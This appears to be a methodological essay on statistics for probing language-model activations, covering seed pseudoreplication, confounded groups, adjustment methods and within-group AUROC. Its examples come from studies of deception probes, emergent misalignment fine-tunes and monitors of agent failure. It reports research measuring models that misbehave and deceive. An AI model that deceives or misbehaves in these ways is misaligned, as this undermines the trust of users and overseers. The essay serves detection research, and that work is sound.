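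### One training run is one observation

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a change in training as the difference between the expected outcomes with and without it. They count the seed as part of the training recipe. A claim about what deceptive training does in general, rather than with one seed, therefore needs an average over seeds.

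A thousand responses from one model can't supply that average. Suppose a feature's value varies between responses from the same model with a standard deviation of 1, and retraining the model with a new seed moves its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. With *k* models per condition and *n* responses per model, the standard error of the difference between conditions is

√(2 × (0.25/*k* + 1/(*kn*)))

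| Models per condition | Responses per model | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.23 |

The first, third and fourth rows use the same total number of responses. Spreading them over ten models cuts the error by two thirds, while collecting a hundred times as many from one model makes almost no difference.

A researcher who treated the 1,000 responses per condition as independent would calculate a standard error of √(2/1,000), or 0.045, about a sixteenth of the true figure. Even if deceptive training had no effect on the feature, a standard test at the 5% level would come out significant about 90% of the time. The researcher could not discover the mistake from the data, because with only one model per condition there is no way to separate the effect of deceptive training from the effect of the seeds.

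*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the same error in network simulations, where a student simulates a million packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate the statistics from those numbers. Krishnamachari recommends ten seeds as a practical minimum.

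In research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, large response counts can make a comparison look more convincing than it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 responses from each of three fine-tuned models, eight for each of 168 prompts. The model trained on financial data gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the model trained on medical data. If the responses were independent, this 7.7-point gap would be more than four standard errors. But if retraining either model would change its rate with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard error of the gap would be 7.3 points, almost as large as the gap. The figures are good evidence that these two models differ, but not that financial data cause more misalignment than medical data.

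Some studies repeat training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds, and *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) calculates its confidence intervals from differences between seeds.

To treat the run as the unit, a researcher trains a probe on some of the deceptive and control fine-tunes and tests it on others with new seeds. Suppose each run shifts each of 4,096 coordinates by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.07. Any two runs then typically differ by about 0.1 in each coordinate, which by the earlier calculation is enough for a probe to tell them apart with an AUROC above 0.9999. A new run has its own random shifts, so having learned the old ones doesn't help the probe. To succeed on new runs, it has to use something the deceptive fine-tunes share and the controls lack.

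### Same prompts, different answers

A good control fine-tune starts from the same base model and uses the same prompts, answer format, number of examples and training settings. Only the answers in its training data differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that induce emergent misalignment, such as incorrect legal advice and insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers.

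They measured how often each model showed eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on prompts outside the training domain. If the rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, is a shift of 0.25. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time.

The 104 misaligned fine-tunes shifted by 0.233 on average, and the 104 controls by −0.023. For deception, the shifts were 0.429 and −0.114. The prompts, topic and format therefore explain little of the overall change. Because the averages cover so many fine-tunes, this conclusion does not depend on any single run.

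The result for a particular model and dataset is less certain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. They argue that training randomness cannot explain a difference between a misaligned model and its control, because both used the same seed. However, an appendix says that the seeds differed, so it is unclear whether the pairs shared them. Even a shared seed would not completely rule out randomness as the cause. It can give both runs the same starting weights and order of examples, but different answers lead to different weight updates, and the resulting gap could be specific to that seed.

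A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, one of the controls, shifted by 0.275, more than the average misaligned fine-tune. No other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code data are the only control data that do not reuse the prompts of the misaligned dataset. They match the insecure-code data only in topic and format, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of the shift in the Ministral model trained on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

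However, the other seven models had the same secure-code training and shifted by 0.090 or less, so the data can't be the whole explanation. The Ministral model may be unusually easy to disturb, since it had the largest average shift across the misaligned datasets (0.565) and lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. The run could also be an outlier, which retraining with several seeds would test. Training on secure answers to the original insecure-code prompts would show whether the mismatch in prompts matters.

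These results concern behaviour, and a control that behaves like its base model can still have very different activations. A probe study therefore needs control fine-tunes even when fine-tuning on harmless data leaves behaviour unchanged. However, the controls don't remove *w*. If the bad advice in a dataset is shorter or more confident than the good advice, every misaligned fine-tune will learn that style along with the misalignment, whatever its seed. Matching the answers for length and tone would reduce this problem, as would using several datasets that teach the same behaviour in different styles.

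### How the test model was made

Repeating one training recipe with new seeds shows whether a result is stable for that recipe, but training the same behaviour into a model another way may give a different result. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 model organisms covering three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested whether four interpretability tools could identify the quirk.

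The tools' success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the base model. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to a correct identification 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which makes a quirk easier to find, and that models trained by imitation do not pick up this style. If so, some of the tools' success comes from *w* rather than from the quirk.

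When Szablewski and colleagues retrained one quirk on newly generated data, it was generally harder to identify with the tools, although the models showed it equally often. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reliably weakened the traces, but they did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

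Changing the order of the training data made little difference to the tools' scores across three runs of each training method. The test used only one quirk, false beliefs about baking, which the tools rarely identified in any version, so the scores had little room to vary. It also changed only the data order, whereas Chen and colleagues' seeds changed the starting weights as well. Still, scores differed much more between training methods than between reruns. A researcher who has already trained models with several seeds using one method may therefore learn more by adding a second method than by adding more seeds.

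## Adjusting for group when the data are already collected

Training more models is expensive, and sometimes a researcher has only a finished dataset. The researcher can then correct some of the bias by calculation. In the 200-answer example, where model B produced 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers, the pooled difference of means was *a* + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) = 1.4, although the true effect of deception, *a*, was −0.2.

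Reweighting and subsampling remove the error term *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) by making model B's share of the lies, *q*₁, equal to its share of the honest answers, *q*₀. Subtracting group means, adding group terms to a regression and residualizing instead try to remove *b*, the gap between the models. The brain-imaging study *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* describes the same choice between breaking the confound's link to the label and breaking its link to the data.

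| Adjustment | Average estimate of *a* | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Subsampling to 40 answers | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Reweighting | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| Subtracting each model's mean | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Regression with group terms | −0.2 | 0.24 |

### Reweighting and subsampling

Each model has only 10 examples of its rarer label. Subsampling therefore keeps 10 lies and 10 honest answers from each model and discards the other 160. Reweighting keeps every answer and gives it the weight

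(model's share × label's share) / share of that model and label together

A lie from model A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5, and a lie from model B gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. Each rarer answer counts nine times as much as each common one. Reweighting is more precise than subsampling because it uses all the data.

Both methods need every group to contain both labels, and both assume that the rare examples are typical. If model A's 10 lies all came from one role-play scenario, that scenario would make up half the total weight of the lies.

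Reweighting can also fail without warning. If the activations are linearly separable and the regularization penalty is almost zero, the boundary that logistic regression learns depends only on the positions of the examples nearest to it, so the weights have no effect.

Subsampling can introduce bias if the researcher chooses examples by a continuous confound. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained classifiers to tell men from women using brain scans of 217 people. Men's brains are larger on average, so the researchers removed scans until brain size had almost no correlation with sex, discarding 46% of the sample for one type of scan and 40% for another. Performance often stayed the same or rose, when it should have dropped.

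The discarded scans tended to be hard to classify. In a simulated dataset chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong but only 20% of the retained ones. Choosing brains by size also selects on the features that reflect size. Drawing answers at random from each combination of model and label avoids this, because chance alone determines which of the 90 common answers stay.

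### Subtracting each group's mean

Subtracting each model's average activation (centring) removes *b* but also part of *a*. A tenth of model A's answers are lies, so its average is 0.1*a*, while model B's average is *b* + 0.9*a*.

| | Expected *x* before | Expected *x* after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lie from model A | *a* | 0.9*a* |
| Honest answer from model A | 0 | −0.1*a* |
| Lie from model B | *a* + *b* | 0.1*a* |
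| Honest answer from model B | *b* | −0.9*a* |

Most lies come from model B, so the average lie is now at 0.1 × 0.9*a* + 0.9 × 0.1*a* = 0.18*a*. The average honest answer is at −0.18*a*, so the pooled difference of means is 0.36*a*, about a third of the true effect.

In general, centring multiplies the effect by the average of π(1 − π) across groups, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where π is a group's rate of deception and *p* is the overall rate. Here the factor is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. It would be 1 if every group had the same rate and 0 if every group had only one label.

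Centring shrinks every coordinate of the difference by the same factor, so a difference-of-means probe still gets the right direction. The shrinkage matters when a researcher compares the size of the effect with that in another dataset, or scores the centred activations. For example, if *a* is 2, the within-model AUROC is 0.92. The pooled AUROC on the centred data is only 0.67, because 81% of the pairs consist of a lie from model B and an honest answer from model A, which are just 0.2*a* apart after centring.

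Centring also leaves a difference between the models. Model B's honest answers are now 0.8*a* away from model A's. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that such a gap is unavoidable for any linear score that has the same average for both models and still tracks the label. Suppose lies score *d* higher than honest answers from the same model, and honest answers average *m*ₐ for model A and *m*ᵦ for model B. The models' overall averages are then *m*ₐ + 0.1*d* and *m*ᵦ + 0.9*d*. These are equal only if *m*ᵦ − *m*ₐ = −0.8*d*, which is zero only if the score no longer separates lies from honest answers.

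The paper tested this on embeddings of chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images that showed a chest tube and 11% of the others. After the researchers removed the overall linear signal for the tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. They instead removed only the differences between groups that appear among examples with the same label. With this method, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost under the first.

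### Regression with group terms

Regression makes the same correction by estimating both effects together. For each coordinate, the researcher fits

*x* = *a*·*y* + (a constant for each model) + noise

This is equivalent to centring both the activation and the label within each model, then finding the slope of the activation against the label. The centred label is 0.9 for a lie and −0.1 for an honest answer from model A, and 0.1 for a lie and −0.9 for an honest answer from model B. The centred activations are *a* times these values, so the slope is *a*. The covariance is still 0.09*a*, but regression divides it by the label variance within models, 0.09, instead of the pooled variance, 0.25.

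This adjustment assumes that deception has the same effect in every group. If it doesn't, the estimate is an average of the groups' effects, weighted by group size times π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of the group's examples that are deceptive. A model that lies half the time gets nearly three times the weight of a model with the same number of examples that lies 10% of the time, and a model that always lies gets no weight. Estimating the effect separately in each group shows whether the average is a reasonable summary.

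Adding the group to a probe's inputs doesn't remove the confound from the probe's score. As Snoek and colleagues point out, you can't tell from accuracy how much of the prediction came from the confound. In the earlier logistic regression example, *x* got its correct weight of −0.2, but most of the prediction came from the model's name. One solution is to include a constant for each group during training, exempt these constants from the penalty, and drop them when scoring. The remaining score, −0.2*x*, has a within-group AUROC of 0.56, but its pooled AUROC is 0.19 because *x* still differs between the models. Even a corrected probe therefore needs to be evaluated within groups.

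Genomics researchers ran into a related problem when they separated the correction from the analysis. Laboratories process samples in batches, and each batch shifts the measurements in its own way. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) describes the danger of a two-step procedure in which the researcher uses regression to estimate the batch effects and subtracts them, then analyses the result as if there had never been any batches. The estimated difference between treatments is correct on average, but its standard error is too small.

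Their formula for the effective sample size adds up 1/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) across batches, where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of samples in a batch with each treatment. Treating the two models as batches gives 9 + 9 = 18. A researcher who ignored the models would calculate 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. With a noise variance of 1, the true standard error is 1/√18 = 0.24, but the researcher would report 1/√50 = 0.14. A test at the 5% level would then find a nonexistent effect about 24% of the time. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not lower this rate, because both effective sample sizes would grow by the same factor.

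Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The two-step procedure found 2,011 genes whose activity differed between the drugs, while including batch in the statistical model found 11. In a less imbalanced dataset, the counts were 1,003 and 377. The two-step procedure also produced too many small *p*-values when they replaced the measurements with random numbers.

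### Centring without labels

Regression with group terms requires labels, but *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential probing method that doesn't. The method, Contrast-Consistent Search, is meant to find a model's internal representation of truth without using labels for which statements are true. The researchers wrote each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a direction that assigns the two statements opposite truth values with high confidence.

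The statements in each pair also end in different words, "Yes" and "No", so a probe could satisfy the same conditions by detecting the word. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and did the same separately for the "No" statements. All the statements in each group end in the same word, so the subtraction removes that word's average effect.

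The subtraction preserves the full difference between true and false statements only if each half contains equal numbers of both. Burns and colleagues had balanced the labels, so their data came close to meeting this condition. If "Yes" had been correct for 90% of the questions, then 90% of the "Yes" statements and 10% of the "No" statements would have been true. The subtraction would then have shrunk the difference to 0.36 of its original size, as in the example with two models.

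This normalization dealt only with the group that Burns and colleagues knew about. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added one of two random words to each prompt. The probes often detected the random word instead of the truth. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the word's effect doesn't cancel, even though both statements in a pair contain it, because models also represent combinations, such as a particular random word with "Yes".

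They found the groups by clustering the activations, then normalized the "Yes" and "No" statements separately within each cluster. They clustered the average activation of each pair. Because one statement in every pair is true and the other false, truth largely cancels in this average, so the clusters are unlikely to separate true statements from false ones. On a Mistral model, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression trained with labels. Clustering can help when nobody recorded the groups, but only if the groups are prominent enough to form clusters.

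### Residualization

Residualization predicts each coordinate of the activation from nuisance variables and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If group is the only nuisance variable, the prediction is the group's mean, so residualization is the same as centring and shrinks the effect in the same way. It is more useful for variables such as the length of an answer, which don't divide the data into a few groups. The usual version is linear, so it doesn't remove any curved relationship between length and the activations.

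Regressing a confound out of the whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy far below chance. Snoek and colleagues found this when they adjusted their scans for brain size. In simulations with no real signal, accuracy fell as the correlation between the confound and the label rose, reaching 0% with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features.

The arithmetic is simplest when every lie comes from model B and every honest answer from model A. Centring each model's data on the full dataset then gives lies and honest answers exactly the same average in every coordinate. If the lies average slightly higher than the honest answers in the training folds, they must average slightly lower in the test fold. The probe learns these chance differences, which are all reversed in the test fold. With a thousand coordinates, the small errors add up, and the probe reliably mistakes lies for honest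 answers and honest answers for lies.

Snoek and colleagues solved the problem by fitting the regression on the training folds only and applying it unchanged to the test fold. Accuracy in the simulations returned to chance. The brain classifiers performed above chance, but worse than before the correction. This version has no stored mean for a group absent from the training data. A researcher could estimate one from the new group's unlabelled activations, but the estimate would depend on how often that group lies.

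Residualization can also fail when the relationship between the nuisance and the label changes. Suppose a researcher computes each model's mean from the original data, then applies the correction to new data in which model A tells 90% of the lies. After correction, the pooled difference is 0.36*a* in the old data and 1.64*a* in the new data, although the effect of deception is the same. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) proves that the expected prediction error after residualization depends on how strongly the confound and the outcome are associated in the test data.

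Results on language models are consistent with this. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) trained probes on one set of maths problems, GSM8K, and tested them on another, MATH. For all three models, AUROC dropped more with residualization for surface features than without it: 0.335 versus 0.106 for Gemma 3, 0.249 versus 0.125 for Qwen2.5, and 0.405 versus 0.270 for Llama 3.1. According to the paper, this does not prove that residualization caused the extra loss, because the study didn't compare the probes at equal precision or refit the correction on the new problems.

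The most important assumption is that the nuisance variable isn't part of the property under study. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested a case where this clearly holds, because the nuisance variable was whether a program had comments, which doesn't affect whether it works. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, preferred a correct program to a faulty one 50.7% of the time when only the faulty one had comments, and 61.5% of the time when only the correct one did. Residualizing the scores for surface features reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7 and barely changed the average advantage of correct programs over faulty ones.

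Surface features may be related to quality in ordinary text. Weon and Kang found that, on question-answering and inference datasets, residualization improved agreement with human labels on examples that a predictor using only surface features got wrong. But wherever it did, agreement over the whole dataset fell. The same could happen with deception. If lies are longer because a liar has to invent supporting details, removing length also removes some evidence of lying.

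### When group and label coincide

All of these adjustments fail if every lie comes from model B and every honest answer from model A. No balanced subsample exists, and reweighting would require dividing by zero. Regression has no unique solution because the label and the indicator for model B are identical columns.

If each model either always lies or always answers honestly, centring and residualization give the same result whatever the activations contained. Setting each model's average activation to zero also sets the averages for lies and for honest answers to zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant one on any convex loss, including the log-loss that logistic regression minimises.

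To prove this, let a linear predictor output *w*·*h* + *c* for activation *h*. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss within a class is at least the loss at the average output, *w*·*μ* + *c*, where *μ* is the class's average activation. Both classes have the same *μ*, so the predictor's total loss is at least that of the constant *w*·*μ* + *c*. Removing the group's linear signal has therefore also removed the label's.

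A more sophisticated adjustment would not help. Suppose that in one world, deception raises *x* by 2 and the models are otherwise identical (*a* = 2, *b* = 0). In another, deception has no effect and model B's activations are 2 higher for an unrelated reason (*a* = 0, *b* = 2). If *y* = *g* for every answer, the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and both worlds give *x* = 2*y* + noise. The activations, labels and group names then have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no calculation on them can distinguish the world with a deception signal from the world without one.

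The only solutions are to collect data in which the label and group differ or to use outside knowledge about *a* or *b*. This problem is perfect aliasing, which also affected the truth probe trained only on ally trials. In genomics, *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes experiments in which each batch contains only one treatment as extreme but not uncommon.

A few exceptions make the problem solvable in principle but may not help much in practice. If model B told 99 lies and gave one honest answer, and model A told one lie and gave 99 honest answers, the regression estimate would have a standard error of 0.71, because it would depend almost entirely on the two exceptions.

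### Three benchmarks as three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) residualized a dataset of this kind in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations.) They used a different benchmark for each kind of reasoning and took 250 questions from each.

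| Reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | 2 |

A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The labels for kind of reasoning and for benchmark are identical, so a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. Sahoo and colleagues then residualized the activations for the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the separation was "entirely" due to format.

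The result does not support that conclusion. Benchmark and label are the same variable here, so removing benchmark would have brought a linear probe down to about chance even if Qwen had three distinct ways of reasoning and represented them perfectly. The experiment shows that reasoning and format can't be distinguished in this dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point. A linear probe fitted to the erased data scores at chance by construction, so its score is no evidence that the erasure will work on new data.

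Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal along with format, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work. That would be more informative, but the number of options also identifies every abductive question, so removing it would still remove much of any difference between abduction and the other two kinds of reasoning. When they compared LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained almost perfect. The number of options therefore can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, but the two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, topic and style.

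It is also unclear whether they fitted the regression inside each cross-validation fold. If they fitted it to all 750 examples at once, the effect that Snoek and colleagues found should have pushed accuracy below 33.3%.

The paper's reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier using only the number of options also looks wrong. Every question with two options is abductive, and guessing "deductive" for every question with four options would be right half the time. That gives 250 + 250 correct answers out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier that gave the same answer every time would get 33.3%, so the reported figure understates how well the number of options predicts the question type.

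The paper offers two other kinds of evidence. One measures how similar the activations for the model's written reasoning are to those for descriptions of the three kinds. The best match was the intended kind 42.5% of the time, which Sahoo and colleagues describe as only slightly above chance. With so many responses, however, the excess is about five standard errors. It could reflect a real difference in reasoning, or it could arise because the benchmarks' topics resemble the descriptions to different degrees.

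The other is a steering test, in which the researchers added the direction from one kind's average activation to another's while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The reported *p*-value of 0.286 corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

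The test used at most 15 questions, and with 15 the gap would be little more than one question. A sample that small could easily miss a useful effect, so the result is weak evidence that the direction has no causal role. A significant result would also have been inconclusive, because the direction is the difference between two benchmarks and could change the answers through format as well as reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues recommend building benchmarks in which all three kinds of reasoning share the same format, number of options and vocabulary. Such benchmarks would allow comparisons that no adjustment can recover from their data.

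## Scoring a probe within groups

Balancing or adjusting the training data changes what a probe learns, but detecting group identity can still raise its pooled AUROC. It can't raise the within-group AUROC, so researchers should report both the pooled and within-group values.

### Reporting both scores

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues study monitors that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task, such as fixing a software bug. They recommend reporting the pooled AUROC along with the within-group AUROC, the gap between the two, and the share of positive-negative pairs that come from the same group.

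The smaller the share of same-group pairs, the less pooled AUROC can reflect performance within groups. In one dataset, an agent attempted 500 tasks ten times each, and only 0.068% of the pairs came from the same task. If a monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and its ranking of attempts at different tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

A within-group AUROC uses only groups that contain both labels, so it helps to report how many such groups there are. In the same dataset, the agent both succeeded and failed on 203 of the 500 tasks. A within-task result describes those 203 and may not hold for tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

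### Weighting the groups

A researcher has to decide how much each group counts when combining the groups' AUROCs into one figure. Suppose a model attempts two problems 256 times each. It fails 128 attempts at the first problem and 4 at the second. A probe's AUROC is 0.5 on the first problem and 0.9 on the second.

| Weight of each problem | Combined AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Number of success-failure pairs (16,384 and 1,008) | 0.52 |
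| Number of failures (128 and 4) | 0.51 |
| Equal | 0.70 |

Weighting by pairs gives the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random same-group pair, which is the within-group term of the pooled AUROC. Equal weights describe performance on a typical group, and Ghinassi and colleagues used them to summarise their four question sets. However, small groups add a lot of noise to an equally weighted average. Here, the 0.9 depends on only four failures.

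Random-effects weighting, a method from meta-analysis, gives more weight to groups with precise estimates, but makes the weights more equal if the groups seem to differ by more than chance. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) uses it to combine AUROCs from separate patient cohorts.

The researcher should choose the weighting before seeing the results. If different weightings give very different answers, as they do in the table, the individual groups' AUROCs are more informative than any average.

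### Intervals and significance tests

Examples from the same group are not independent, so researchers usually get a confidence interval by resampling whole groups. They draw groups at random with replacement, keep every example from each group drawn, and recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this a thousand or more times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling whole groups doesn't work with very few groups. With two models, A and B, there are only three different resamples: A twice, B twice, or one of each. It is better to report a separate AUROC for each model, with an interval from resampling that model's answers, and to limit the claim to those two models.

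The permutation test also has to account for the groups, because a probe that detects only the group can pass the standard version. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffle outcomes within each group, so every group keeps its original number of failures. Knowing the group therefore helps predict the real labels no more than the shuffled ones.

If a probe has no within-group signal, its pair-weighted AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

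√(Σ *P*·*N*·(*P* + *N* + 1)/12) / Σ *P*·*N*

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative examples in a group. For a single group with five of each, this is 0.19. For 100 such groups it is 0.019. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard deviations, so 100 groups of ten would usually reveal a within-group AUROC of 0.554 but could easily miss one of 0.53.

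Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on an agent's activations early in its attempts. Over 142 tasks, the probes' average within-task AUROC was 0.513. The researchers could rule out values of about 0.554 or higher, but they couldn't rule out a weak signal.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained probes to predict, from the start of a model's written reasoning, whether it would solve a maths problem. After four tokens, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84. David concluded that reasoning models internally assess their chances of success long before they reach an answer.

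The models attempted each problem once, so the data contained no same-problem pairs. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor that used only the easy/hard label would have an AUROC of 0.77. When David scored the two halves separately, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. But problems within each half also differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show that the probe detects how an attempt is going.

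Bulut reconstructed David's probe using data that allow a stricter test. The data are a public collection of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's attempts at 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. He ran the saved attempts through a compressed copy of the model to get the activations, then trained probes on some problems and tested them on others.

| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
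| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled result at four tokens was close to David's, but the within-problem AUROC was no better than chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It stayed within the range expected by chance at all ten points Bulut tested. The pooled AUROC fell quickly as the reasoning went on, whereas a probe that tracked the progress of an attempt should have improved. Bulut's explanation is that activations on the first few tokens still carry information about the problem, which fades as the model writes.

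The two columns come from different sets of attempts. The pooled figures use eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, while the within-problem figures use all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of successes and failures. The drop from 0.849 to 0.496 therefore compares different samples, and a pooled AUROC for the 22 problems would have made the comparison cleaner. The conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the drop, because an AUROC of 0.496 is at chance whatever the pooled figure is. The 22 problems also supply 84% of all the same-problem pairs with opposite outcomes. Bulut weighted the problems by their number of failures, but weighting by pairs gives a similar result (0.515, with an interval of 0.481 to 0.562).

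The difficulty measure that reached 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's attempts was crude. Bulut scored each of the 192,315 attempts by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the 91,573 problems, there was only one other attempt, so the score was 0 or 1. Even so, 0.873 is within the range of the published probes that Bulut reviewed (0.79 to 0.95). On 64 science questions with 256 attempts each, the same measure reached 0.917.

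A success rate that leaves out the attempt being scored works for pooled data but not within a problem. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets a score of 5/9 and each failed one gets 6/9. Every failure then outranks every success, and the within-problem AUROC is 0. The correct reference value is 0.5, the AUROC of a score that is the same for every attempt.

Despite the chance-level result, the activations might contain a weaker signal about the attempt, which a probe trained on many problems at once could miss if it picked up difficulty instead. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 (0.522 to 0.588), and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

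He also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Most of the signal was in three of them, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 at token 4. When Bulut shuffled the labels within problems, the best of the 22 probes scored between 0.53 and 0.76, so 0.92 and 0.84 are well above the chance range and 0.78 is only slightly above it. In the two problems with the clearest signal, failed attempts were typically a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average weighted by failures. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

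### When each group has one example

A researcher can't compute a within-group AUROC with only one attempt per problem, but can still measure how much the probe improves on a group-only baseline. A test problem has no earlier attempts from which to calculate a success rate, so the baseline has to predict success from facts known before the model starts, such as the problem's topic and length. The researcher trains one classifier on those facts and another on the facts plus the activations, then compares them on held-out problems.

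Bulut did this with two small models and 89 maths problems. His baseline used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, five statistics about its text and the name of the model. It had an AUROC of 0.828 on the test problems. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.853. The interval for the gain of 0.026 is wide, from −0.054 to 0.167, because the test included only 33 attempts. The experiment found no clear benefit from the added measurements, but it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

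The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, and the test excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

| Questions | Baseline | Gain in AUROC from activations |
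| --- | --- | --- |
| First set (599) | Token probabilities | 0.243 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token probabilities | 0.153 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token probabilities and six facts about the question | 0.053 |

The interval for the last gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109. A researcher who had stopped at the first row would have reported a large effect. The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 doesn't mean that two thirds of the probe's signal is difficulty, because Kirin changed how the combined classifier worked between those two rows. Kirin makes no claim about the share.

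Kirin originally compressed 24,576 activation values together with a handful of baseline features. The baseline features ended up with almost no weight, so the combined classifier performed like one that used only activations. Compressing the activations first and then adding the baseline features fixed this mistake, which would be easy to repeat.

### Other cues within a group

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but the answers can still differ in many ways besides correctness. In a separate test on the second set, Kirin's probe ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (64% to 83%). A simple word-frequency classifier, given the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens, was right on 75% of the pairs, and a fine-tuned language model given the same text was right on 72%. The probe therefore had no clear advantage over methods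 that used only the text.

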